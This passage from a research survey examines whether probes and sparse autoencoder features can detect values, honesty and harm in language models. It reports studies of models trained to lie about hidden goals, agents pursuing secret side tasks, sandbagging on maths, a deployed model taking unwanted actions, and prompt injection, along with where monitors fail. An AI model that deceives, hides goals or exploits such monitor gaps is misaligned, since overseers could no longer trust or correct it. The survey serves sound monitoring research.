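Beaglehole and colleagues, who combined probes from every layer to detect hallucinations, also surveyed 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives examples of fears (of marriage, insects or buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful), attachment to places (Boston) and personas (Ada Lovelace). The team used recursive feature machines to find each concept. This method learns which directions in the activations matter most for telling two sets of prompts apart.

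Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, repeated the survey on Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts asked for thoughts on statements such as "Life is what you make of it", and half began with an instruction to play a role, such as someone afraid of marriage. They varied only the token from which they read the activations. The original survey used the marker that closes the label for the assistant's turn. They also tried the marker that opens this label, and a method that chose a token at each layer by how strongly it attended to the added instruction. The table shows the share of concepts that they could steer.

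| Class | Closing marker (original choice) | Opening marker | Token chosen at each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| Places | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 36.3% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% |

The model seemed to represent moods clearly and fears poorly largely because of the token originally chosen. Reading the opening marker instead, two tokens earlier, almost removes the difference. Giving more weight to prompts where attention from the token to the instruction was stronger then raised the overall success rate above 90%, so the model did represent most of the concepts that had seemed impossible to steer.

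The five classes don't separate abstract from concrete concepts. A button is concrete, but a fear of buttons is a state of mind. People use few of the concepts to judge conduct. The survey also measured steering, which can fail even where a probe succeeds. Its main lesson here is that comparing "table" with "justice" requires testing several tokens for both before concluding that either is harder, because moving two tokens back can change a class's success rate by more than 60 percentage points.

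### Do values get a sparse feature of their own?

Both surveys began with a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need one, so its features could serve as an inventory of what a model represents. If such inventories had many features for objects but few for values, that might suggest that models represent values less cleanly.

The first difficulty is that many features don't correspond to any obvious concept. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examined which words each feature makes a model more likely to produce. On average, 24% of features in one Gemma 2 model and 26% in another favoured a coherent group of words. These shares depend on the cut-offs they chose, and the remaining features may have other functions, such as directing the model's attention.

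Among the features that passed the test in Gemma-2-9B, one promotes words about freezers and ice, another promotes words such as "positive" and "favourable", and a third promotes words about trust. This shows that an abstract concept related to values can have its own feature. But the trust feature promotes both "trusted" and "distrust", so it appears to represent trust as a topic. That makes it a poor basis for a monitor that should react only when somebody breaks trust.

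Yu and colleagues, by contrast, failed to find a feature for loyalty. Neither result is much evidence about values in general, and none of these studies counted how often values and equally common objects get their own features.

### Splitting, absorption and missed cases

The set of features also changes with the size of the autoencoder. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. For example, it might replace a single feature for dishonesty with separate features for forged documents, false alibis and insurance fraud. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger autoencoders learn some concepts that smaller ones missed. They may also learn narrow combinations of concepts, because this lets them describe each text with fewer active features.

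Feature absorption, which kept the feature for words beginning with S from activating on "short", is harder to notice. Similarly, a dishonesty feature could activate on many kinds of lie but not on forgery, because a separate forgery feature activates instead. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the dishonesty feature would miss this gap.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test for such gaps. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured the feature's sensitivity, which is the share of the new passages that also activated it. Of 1,347 features in Gemma-2-2B that seemed easy to interpret, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Poor imitations weren't the main cause of low sensitivity. When people compared passages without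 knowing their origin, they rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it.

Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. A larger autoencoder therefore gives a more detailed set of features, but the features are less reliable on average.

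The real figures may be worse, because Tian and colleagues tested only features that were fairly common and still activated on short extracts. These criteria excluded 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders. A feature for betrayal could easily be among those excluded, since recognising betrayal often requires knowing what somebody promised several paragraphs earlier.

Low sensitivity is a particular problem for a monitor that uses a single sparse feature. With a linear probe, an engineer can lower the threshold to catch more cases, though this also produces more false alarms. A sparse feature is exactly zero on both the missed cases and most harmless text, so no threshold can separate them.

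### Comparisons with simpler methods

In 2025, Wu and colleagues used a benchmark called AxBench to test whether sparse features detect concepts better than vectors made from labelled examples. Scherbakov and colleagues cite it as evidence that difference-in-means vectors can beat sparse features at both detection and steering. According to *MetaSteer* (2026), AxBench's main dataset has 500 concepts, which Wu and colleagues drew at random from feature descriptions in GemmaScope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.

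This choice should favour sparse autoencoders, since every concept on the test already has a feature attached to it. That they still lost is a bad sign for using single features as monitors. However, some of the descriptions may be wrong. If a feature responds only to legal contracts but its description says "agreements", it will miss an agreement made by handshake, partly because the description is too broad. The choice also means that AxBench can't show which concepts the autoencoders lack.

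Other comparisons have had similar results. Scherbakov and colleagues also cite a Google DeepMind team that reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks in 2025 and gave them a lower priority. Scherbakov and colleagues aren't neutral, since they propose a rival method and several of them wrote another critique of sparse autoencoders. Still, the results agree with the evidence on sensitivity.

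The problem seems to extend beyond values. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested autoencoders on simple concepts, such as whether the subject of a sentence is "actor" or its verb is "see". Standard autoencoders rebuilt the activations well, but their features matched these concepts less closely than those of autoencoders that had been given the right answers during training. A standard autoencoder's failure to find "loyalty" may therefore have nothing to do with how abstract the concept is.

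### What a missing feature shows

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. The first is 1 if a text involves betrayal and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the setting is marriage and −1 if it is espionage. Stories about adultery then have the activation (1, 1), and stories about treason have (1, −1). An autoencoder could learn one feature for betrayal and one for each setting, but then every story would need two active features. If it instead learns one feature for adultery and one for treason, each story needs only one. The training objective favors fewer active features, so the autoencoder may not learn a betrayal feature at all. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) would still detect betrayal perfectly, because it gives both kinds of story a score of 1 and texts without betrayal a score of 0.

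*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) makes the more general point that an autoencoder may contain information about a concept even when no single feature is active on every example of it. Several features together might cover the concept, as adultery and treason do here. But counting active features isn't a safe way to measure how diffuse a concept is. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives preliminary evidence that when researchers alter a text's meaning, the change in its set of active features doesn't match the change that people see.

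If an autoencoder has no feature for a concept, an engineer can't get a ready-made monitor for that concept from it. The missing feature would be evidence of a weak representation only if linear probes trained on many varied examples also failed to detect the concept, and if objects that appear equally often in the training text did have their own features.

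## Honesty: from truth directions to deception probes

Researchers have trained probes for dishonesty on more than 150,000 varied examples, and these probes work far better than earlier ones. But the researchers also narrowed what counts as dishonest and used larger probes, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that models represent honesty cleanly.

### What an honesty probe might detect

A statement can be false without being a lie, and a true statement can mislead. Suppose a coding assistant reports on some software tests:

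| What the assistant does | Is the statement false? | Does the assistant believe it is false? | Does it mean to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads a log and says that the tests passed when one failed | Yes | No | No |
| Knows that a test failed and says that they all passed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thinks that a test failed and says that they all passed, which turns out to be true | No | Yes | Yes |
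| Skips a test it expects to fail and says that "the tests I ran passed" | No | No | Yes |

Each column requires a different detector, and only the knowing lie about the failed test would trigger all three. People also treat lying as a matter of degree, as Coleman and Kay's stories showed, so some cases would be borderline even for a perfect detector.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that language models looking for deception in people's writing tend to judge honesty by factual accuracy. A probe can learn the same shortcut if every false statement in its training data is also a lie.

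### Truth directions

Researchers first looked for representations of truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without using labels. Marks and Tegmark then found a direction that separated true statements from false ones, and pushing activations along it made models treat false statements as true. These studies mostly gave models ready-made statements, so they tested whether a model represents truth but not whether it represents its own lies.

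Some of the classifiers failed on the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes misclassified negated versions of the statements they had been trained on. Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024, which a toy example can illustrate. Suppose activations have two numbers. One is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The other does the same for ordinary statements but reverses when the statement contains "not":

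- "The sky is blue" is (1, 1).
- "The sky is green" is (−1, −1).
- "The sky is not green" is (1, −1).
- "The sky is not blue" is (−1, 1).

Both numbers track the truth equally well on statements without "not", so a probe trained only on those statements might learn the weights (0.3, 0.7). It would give "The sky is blue" a score of 1 but "The sky is not green" a score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, misclassifying this true statement as false. Adding negated statements to the training data solves the problem, because only one of the numbers tracks the truth across both kinds of statement.

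*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same problem in a game where a model should answer allies truthfully and rivals falsely. With an ally, the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those conversations may learn either one. If it learns the second, its scores reverse when the model talks to a rival, which could make it look as if the model had stopped representing the truth. Probes trained on conversations with allies followed the truth in the middle layers and reversed only in later ones. The paper recommends training on both honest and deceptive conversations.

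### Truth and logical validity

A truth direction can also overlap with the direction for another abstract property. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) compares truth with validity, which depends only on whether a conclusion follows from its premises. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. Qwen2.5-32B correctly classified every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of those with a false one. It correctly classified 98% of invalid arguments with false conclusions and 68% of those with true ones.

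The researchers computed difference-in-means vectors for truth and validity. In two models, the average cosine between them was 0.53 to 0.64. The validity vector had a cosine of only 0.10 to 0.13 with a vector for whether one word names a broader category than another, and −0.12 to −0.17 with a vector for harmlessness. Adding the truth vector could make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the validity vector could change its judgement of whether a statement was true.

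The method may have created part of this overlap. Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped arguments by the model's own answers, and the model tends to label arguments with true conclusions as valid. If the four kinds of argument were equally common, about 68% of those Qwen2.5-32B labels valid would have true conclusions, compared with 33% of those it labels invalid. The validity vector would therefore partly reflect whether conclusions are true. This bias can't explain all of the overlap, because the overlap was still at least 0.53 when the models reasoned step by step, and that reasoning almost removed the bias in Qwen3-14B. The two vectors might also share a general direction for agreeing with a statement, since neither comparison task involves agreement.

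Honesty could similarly overlap with truth. If it does, a lie detector will give high scores to honest statements that sound unlikely.

### A probe for instructions to deceive

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a deception probe that many later studies adapt. They put the same simple factual statement in a model's response after two different instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person, and trained a linear probe to tell the two cases apart. They left out the last five tokens of each response, so the probe's input included "The blue whale is the" but not whether the sentence ended with "largest" or "smallest".

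The probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests involving insider trading and deliberate underperformance. Its creators reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a problem in the published code that set the threshold. With the correction, the probe caught 73.2%.

This probe learns to detect an instruction to deceive, which isn't the same as a lie. If a model sometimes tells the truth despite the instruction, detecting the instruction won't separate its lies from its honest answers. In the game with allies and rivals, *The Truth Was Never Gone* found that probes of this type did not consistently rank lies above truthful answers.

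*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested the probe on Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a game where the model was explicitly told to lie, but 0.374 on questions that put the model under pressure to lie. An AUROC below 0.5 means that honest answers usually scored as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flags its truthful answer to a safety question as deceptive.

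### One direction or many

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* then changed the instructions to train separate probes for 16 kinds of deception, such as white lies, forgery and evasion. The original probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. The single probe that performed best overall on separate validation data reached 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

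That last figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the dataset they tested it on. When they chose a probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance. On new examples of a known kind of deception, the matching probe beat the original for 12 of the 16 kinds but was among the best three probes for only 8, so the kinds overlap. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies gave very similar scores, while the counterfeiting probe behaved differently from the rest.

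Even the best specialised probes would make poor monitors. If scores are normally distributed, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 catches only about 13% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. The paper concludes that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But a probe that detected only traces of the instructions' wording would probably produce the same pattern. The instructions define the two classes, and every fact appears with both instructions, so the facts can't help a probe tell the classes apart.

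Probes did much better when their training and test examples came from the same dataset, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found a similar contrast in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested whether more flexible probes transfer better. The table shows some of their AUROCs for four kinds of lie, at the deeper of two layers.

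| Probe | About being a human or an AI | About knowing the user's gender | Wrong answers to hazardous questions | About having hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, logistic | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Linear, difference in means | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Quadratic | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Linear, trained on half of the same dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The quadratic probe can use products of pairs of numbers in an activation, but it transferred no better overall than the logistic one. The AUROC of 0.13 is more informative than 0.5 would be, because reversing the probe's scores would give 0.87. The probe seems to have learned something that correlates with lying in its training data but with honesty in the test data. Labeling errors, which Cooney and colleagues found for lies about hazardous topics, may also contribute.

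The near-perfect scores in the last row may partly reflect quirks of each dataset, such as how denials and admissions are worded. Those probes also had the advantage of reading the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its response was deceptive.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, tried to count the directions. They asked models to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of argument apart. They then erased the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than guessing. This took about 20 rounds for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 for a 14-billion-parameter one.

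This method can count too many directions. Suppose honest texts average (0, 0) and deceptive texts average (4, 4), so the two groups differ along a single line. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first number and 2 in the second, the best probe relies more on the first because it is less noisy. This probe has weights (4, 1) and is 99% accurate. Those weights don't point along the line between the averages, so erasing their direction leaves part of the difference behind. A new probe is still 77% accurate, and the method counts two directions instead of one.

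Boxo and colleagues also doubt that their examples are true deception, because the models were following requests to argue for a wrong answer.

### Models trained to lie

Smith and colleagues' objections about role-play and unclear beliefs apply especially to models that researchers train to lie. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned to give that answer automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed something other than what they were trained to say.

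They therefore trained 13 new models and kept only conversations in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Some of the models assumed the user was a man or a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. To check that the belief affected more than the trained answers, the researchers gave these models other tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B used the assumed gender in 78% of these cases.

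Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in testing lie detectors. Showing that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only test detectors on lies they already have some way to detect.

A version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 on lies that models told when instructed to. A new probe reached 0.87. For this probe, the model is asked whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer. Both probes fell to 0.75 on the models trained to lie.

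Cooney and colleagues mainly report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it lets through. On the trained models, this was 0.52 for the older probe and 0.65 for the new one, where 0.5 is guessing. A strict threshold can produce a figure as low as 0.52 even when some signal remains. With normally distributed scores, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 catches only 9% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The older probe did find some signal, but far too little for a reliable monitor.

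Fine-tuning seems to have caused the new probe's decline, because the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85 when a model received the secret about the user's gender in its instructions instead of through training. The older probe did poorly even when the secret was in the instructions. On the trained models, a language model that read their written reasoning did best, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only cases where that reasoning showed the belief.

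### A narrower target and much more data

*Telling FIBS*, an October 2026 paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, avoids some of these difficulties by looking only for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. Its probes aren't meant to detect intent or misleading true statements. This makes labelling much easier, because a label no longer depends on what the model is trying to achieve.

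The label still depends on what the model believes, and the FAR.AI team accepts three kinds of evidence of belief. The conversation may establish a fact, as when a tool reports that a test failed. The model may reliably give a particular answer when nothing pushes it towards another. Or the model may have needed to learn a fact to do well in training. Most of the falsehoods in the training data contradict either the conversation or a well-known fact, so their labels don't depend on which model the team is testing.

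The resulting dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. About three-quarters of the transcripts take a conversation from an existing dataset and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" with the reply "Yes" or "No". "No" is false if the original answer was honest, and "Yes" is false if it was a lie. A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting a false claim earlier in the conversation. The team estimates 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

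They trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers:

- The linear probe reads one token. It has a separate set of weights for each layer and averages the results.
- The two-layer network reads the same token but can also combine an activation's numbers in nonlinear ways.
- The covariance probe reads every token in the last two turns of the conversation. It uses the average of the activations and how they vary together.
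- The transformer probe reads the same tokens and can compare activations across both tokens and layers.

For Qwen3.5-397B, the linear probe has about 25,000 weights and the transformer has 7.3 million.

The team tested the probes on AI agents, some of which had instructions to carry out a hidden task as well as the user's. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the probe on one copy of the conversation with the answer "No" and another with the answer "Yes", and used the difference between the two scores, which cancels out much of the effect of the conversation's other content.

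On two sets of agent tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the probes' main AUROCs were 0.987 and 0.980. The best language models that monitored only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. The harmless cases included steps that agents took before starting the hidden task they had been instructed to carry out, so the probes weren't simply detecting that instruction. A detector that responded only to the instruction would have an AUROC of about 0.83 on SHADE-Arena for Qwen3.5-397B.

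At a 1% false-positive rate, the covariance probe caught 73% of the steps it should have flagged in Qwen3.5-397B's BashArena runs, almost exactly as the formula for normally distributed scores predicts. But the false-positive rate applies to each step, and this agent's honest runs average about 78 steps. If errors were independent, 54% of honest runs would raise at least one false alarm.

Increasing the training set from 39,000 to 153,000 examples raised the AUROC on SHADE-Arena in all 12 combinations of model and probe. The gain was usually 0.01 or less, but was 0.175 for the two-layer network on Kimi K3. This benefit from more data fits Scherbakov and colleagues' survey, in which truthfulness versus lying was among the pairs that needed the most examples to give a stable direction.

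The variety of examples made less difference than the number. With 39,000 examples, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. However, 19 of the 28 families add a follow-up question to an existing conversation, and the agent tests use the same format, so the comparison can't show how well the probes would work without that shared format.

### The same denial from two models

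The FAR.AI team also tested lies that nobody could identify from the text. They asked two models whether they had a hidden goal that only one had been trained to pursue. Both denied it, so only the trained model was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but the transformer probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. The probe wasn't trained on these denials, so it couldn't have learned an incidental difference between the two models from them.

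In another test, a single model had a hidden goal only when its instructions described the user as a business customer. The probe separated the model's lies about this goal from its honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997. When the instructions described the user as being on the free plan, the AUROC fell to 0.745 and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Those denials were arguably sincere, since the model didn't have the goal in that setting. This is good evidence that the probe responds to what the model believes, but it also means testing a model in the wrong setting could miss a hidden goal.

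The probe did less well on some of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained. Its AUROC was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that concealed an assumption about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that denied underperforming at maths. Across all eight models with hidden goals, the probe caught a median of only 40% of lies at a 2% false-positive rate.

The team suspects that the maths model doesn't fully believe it underperforms. When they put an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation, AUROC rose to 0.93. That fits their explanation, but the example also puts evidence of the lie in the text, so the probe no longer has to detect a private belief.

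### Linear probes and larger ones

The FIBS experiments allow a direct comparison between linear probes and larger ones on the same tests:

| Test | Linear | Two-layer network | Covariance | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New FIBS examples, Qwen3.5-397B (AUROC) | 0.925 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| SHADE-Arena, Kimi K3 (AUROC) | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SHADE-Arena, Kimi K3 (caught at 1% false positives) | 16% | 31% | 65% | 61% |
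| SHADE-Arena, Nemotron-3 Ultra (caught at 1% false positives) | 46% | 39% | 29% | 30% |
| Hidden goals, median of eight models (AUROC) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The larger probes did better than the smaller ones on text like the training data. On agents, the covariance and transformer probes caught about four times as many cases as the linear probe in Kimi K3, but fewer than the linear probe in Nemotron-3 Ultra. Probe size made almost no difference on hidden goals.

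The follow-up question may explain that tie. For the hidden-goal results in the table, the team asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" before reading its activations. The question probably causes information about the model's honesty to collect at the token where the linear probe reads. How strongly the model favored admitting the lie over denying it was just as informative, with a median AUROC of 0.91.

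Without a follow-up question, the larger transformer probe had a clearer advantage, with a median AUROC of 0.94 on the seven models from Cooney and colleagues, compared with 0.75 for their best probe. Linear probes trained on FIBS reached 0.74 to 0.86, depending on which of the four deeper layers they read, so the probe's design accounts for roughly half of the improvement or more. The rest could come from the training data or the choice of honest examples, and Cooney and colleagues also averaged their results over versions built on an older model. Their negative result therefore reflects the limits of their probes more than missing information in the activations.

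Larger probes can also make it easier to set a threshold in advance. In a test with false answers to politically sensitive questions, all four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But with thresholds set on FIBS, the linear probe caught only 17% of Kimi K3's false answers, while the covariance and transformer probes caught all of them. None of these three probes flagged an honest answer. The linear probe still ranked the answers well, but its scores shifted on the new kind of text.

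Capable models seem to represent knowing falsehoods clearly enough for a linear probe to detect many of them, given a direct question and a large, well-labelled training set, but I would not call this a clean representation of honesty in general. A linear probe trained on a few simple instructions transfers much less well, and larger probes still help in some models. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always coincide. Because FIBS covers only knowing falsehoods, its results provide no evidence that a probe would detect the assistant that skips a test and truthfully reports that the others passed.

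## Harm: laboratory directions and monitors in use

Google and Anthropic have built probes for harm into the systems that protect their public models. Like the FIBS probes for honesty, these probes target something narrower than the whole concept, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Probes for harm in general have done well in some laboratory tests and very badly in others, and much of the difference comes from their training examples.

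### What counts as harm

A history of poison gas covers a harmful topic but is harmless to read. If a user asks how to make the gas and the model refuses, the conversation contains a harmful request but no harmful answer. A model working as an agent can also do harm that nobody asked for, such as deleting a company's backups while tidying its files.

A detector that responds to the topic would flag a chemistry teacher, and one that responds to requests would miss the deleted backups. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a real case of the last kind of harm, in which a model trained for long tasks took unwanted actions during internal use that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored limited access after adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

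Most of the probes in this section detect harmful requests, and some also detect harmful answers. None is designed to detect harm that a model does on its own initiative.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Models usually refuse harmful requests, so a probe that seems to detect harm may only detect that the model is about to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, told the two apart by comparing a chat model's activations at two tokens. The first is the last token of the user's request, and the second is the last of the few marker tokens that follow the request to signal that it has ended.

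They first located two clusters of activations at each position, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to:

| Request | At the end of the request | After the markers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted it | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
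| Harmless, but the model refused it | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

So the first position tracks whether the request is harmful, and the second tracks how the model will respond. The difference-in-means vectors at the two positions also point in different directions, with a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to slides by Zhao and colleagues. This is weaker evidence than the clusters, because activations at a word and at a marker would probably differ in many ways anyway.

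Adding either vector to a harmless request can make a model refuse it. To test whether the vectors work differently, Zhao and colleagues followed the request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness vector changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally did not change it.

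A reader of the team's post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal. The team agreed that the refusal vector may mainly promote words that express refusal, which could include "No". So the test shows little about refusal in the ordinary sense. It is better evidence about the harmfulness vector, because a vector that only promoted agreement could also produce "Certainly" but wouldn't make the model refuse to help with a cake.

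Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a monitor called Latent Guard. On one class of harmful prompts that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that reads only the text. They chose a class where the difference was especially large, and describe the two monitors as competitive overall. The harmfulness signal also stayed largely unchanged when they retrained a model to accept harmful requests, so a monitor could still work after the model had stopped refusing.

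However, the harmfulness direction varied more between risk categories than the refusal direction did. A single harm probe may therefore lose signal, as an averaged probe does when each context has its own direction.

### Whether refusal has one direction

The idea of a single refusal direction comes from Arditi and colleagues. According to the summary in *HARC* (2026), they computed a difference-in-means vector between harmful and harmless prompts at the tokens after the request, and adding or removing this vector controlled whether the model refused. *HARC* computes both this direction and the harmfulness direction from Zhao and colleagues, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and extends both to the tokens of the model's answer.

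*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later searched for whole regions of the activation space in which every direction controls refusal, and found regions with up to five dimensions in every model it tested. Many directions can therefore make a model refuse, but this doesn't show that the model uses a different one in each context.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) is more relevant to detection, because it computed a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Steering along any of the directions still had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. Results from sparse autoencoders suggest that this is because the types share a core of features, to which each type adds its own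 features that influence the style of the refusal.

If all 11 directions had a cosine of 0.5 with one another and noise were equal in every direction, a probe along their average would keep about 74% of the separation that a probe along each individual direction achieves. A separation (d′) of 3 would fall to 2.2, and the share of cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate would fall from 75% to about 45%. The refusal directions are therefore related but distinct, and a monitor that treats them as one would miss substantially more cases.

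### Alarming words and familiar phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether harm probes detect harm or only features that often accompany it. They trained probes on seven models to tell a set of harmful prompts apart from the ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same sources, but they caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other collections.

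One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged none of the harmful prompts in the HarmBench collection but about 10% of harmless prompts from another collection, Dolly. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain such a collapse. The probe may have learned to separate questions from instructions, because its harmful training examples came from a set called ForbiddenQuestions and its harmless ones came from a set of instructions.

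Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of prompts with harmless ones, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes correctly passed 83–100% of them, so phrasing alone accounted for most of the false alarms. The probes also flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that includes innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

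A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was almost as accurate as the probes on the original data, usually above 95%. A probe could therefore do well in training without using the model's representation of harm. Wang and colleagues got similar results with different layers and types of classifier, and they conclude that probes inherently learn superficial patterns. But every version used the same kind of training data, so the experiments can't show whether the problem comes from probing itself or from the training examples.

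The models themselves classified 96.5–100% of prompts correctly when asked in words whether each prompt was harmful. This suggests that the models had information the probes didn't use, but the evidence is incomplete because the models were asked about the original prompts, not the harmless rewrites that the probes had misclassified.

Training on harder examples helps, but isn't enough by itself. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where both harmful and harmless prompts contain alarming words. The probes clearly beat a classifier that saw only the text. On another benchmark, OR-Bench, their AUROCs fell to 0.67–0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At the default threshold, they caught 59–81% of harmful prompts but also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

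Thresholds transferred even less well. A threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench.

Wording can affect a harm score even when the intent stays the same. Karne (2026) tested this in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* with several versions of 647 harmful requests. On one set of versions, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught 67% of the requests the model refused and only 21% of those the model answered. Karne's version of Latent Guard had a similar gap, catching 66% and 24%. Both monitors therefore did worse on the requests the model answered, where monitoring matters most.

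### Better examples and a direct question

If probes learn shortcuts from their examples, better examples should remove some of the shortcuts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested this on probes for prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to an AI agent in text that the agent reads. A probe could succeed on the original training data by detecting the formatting or position of the text. The researchers therefore added harmless examples with the same position and surrounding text as an attack but no injected instruction, as well as harmless requests in the same format.

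In one set of results, this cut false alarms on harmless look-alikes from 95% to 11%, while the share of plain-text attacks the probe caught barely changed (97% to 96%). In another set, false alarms fell from 81% to 10%, but the share of attacks caught also fell, from 89% to 58%. Matched examples can thus remove a shortcut that was helping the probe catch real attacks.

Karne fine-tuned a text guard, a separate model that reads only the prompt, on several wordings of both harmful and harmless requests. The guard then caught 89% of the harmful requests that the monitored model answered, up from 24%. Adding harmless requests that sound harmful, without varying the wording of both classes in the same way, taught the guard a new shortcut. Engineers therefore need to match the wording of the two classes, not just collect difficult harmless examples. Karne tested this on a text guard, so it may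 not work equally well for probes.

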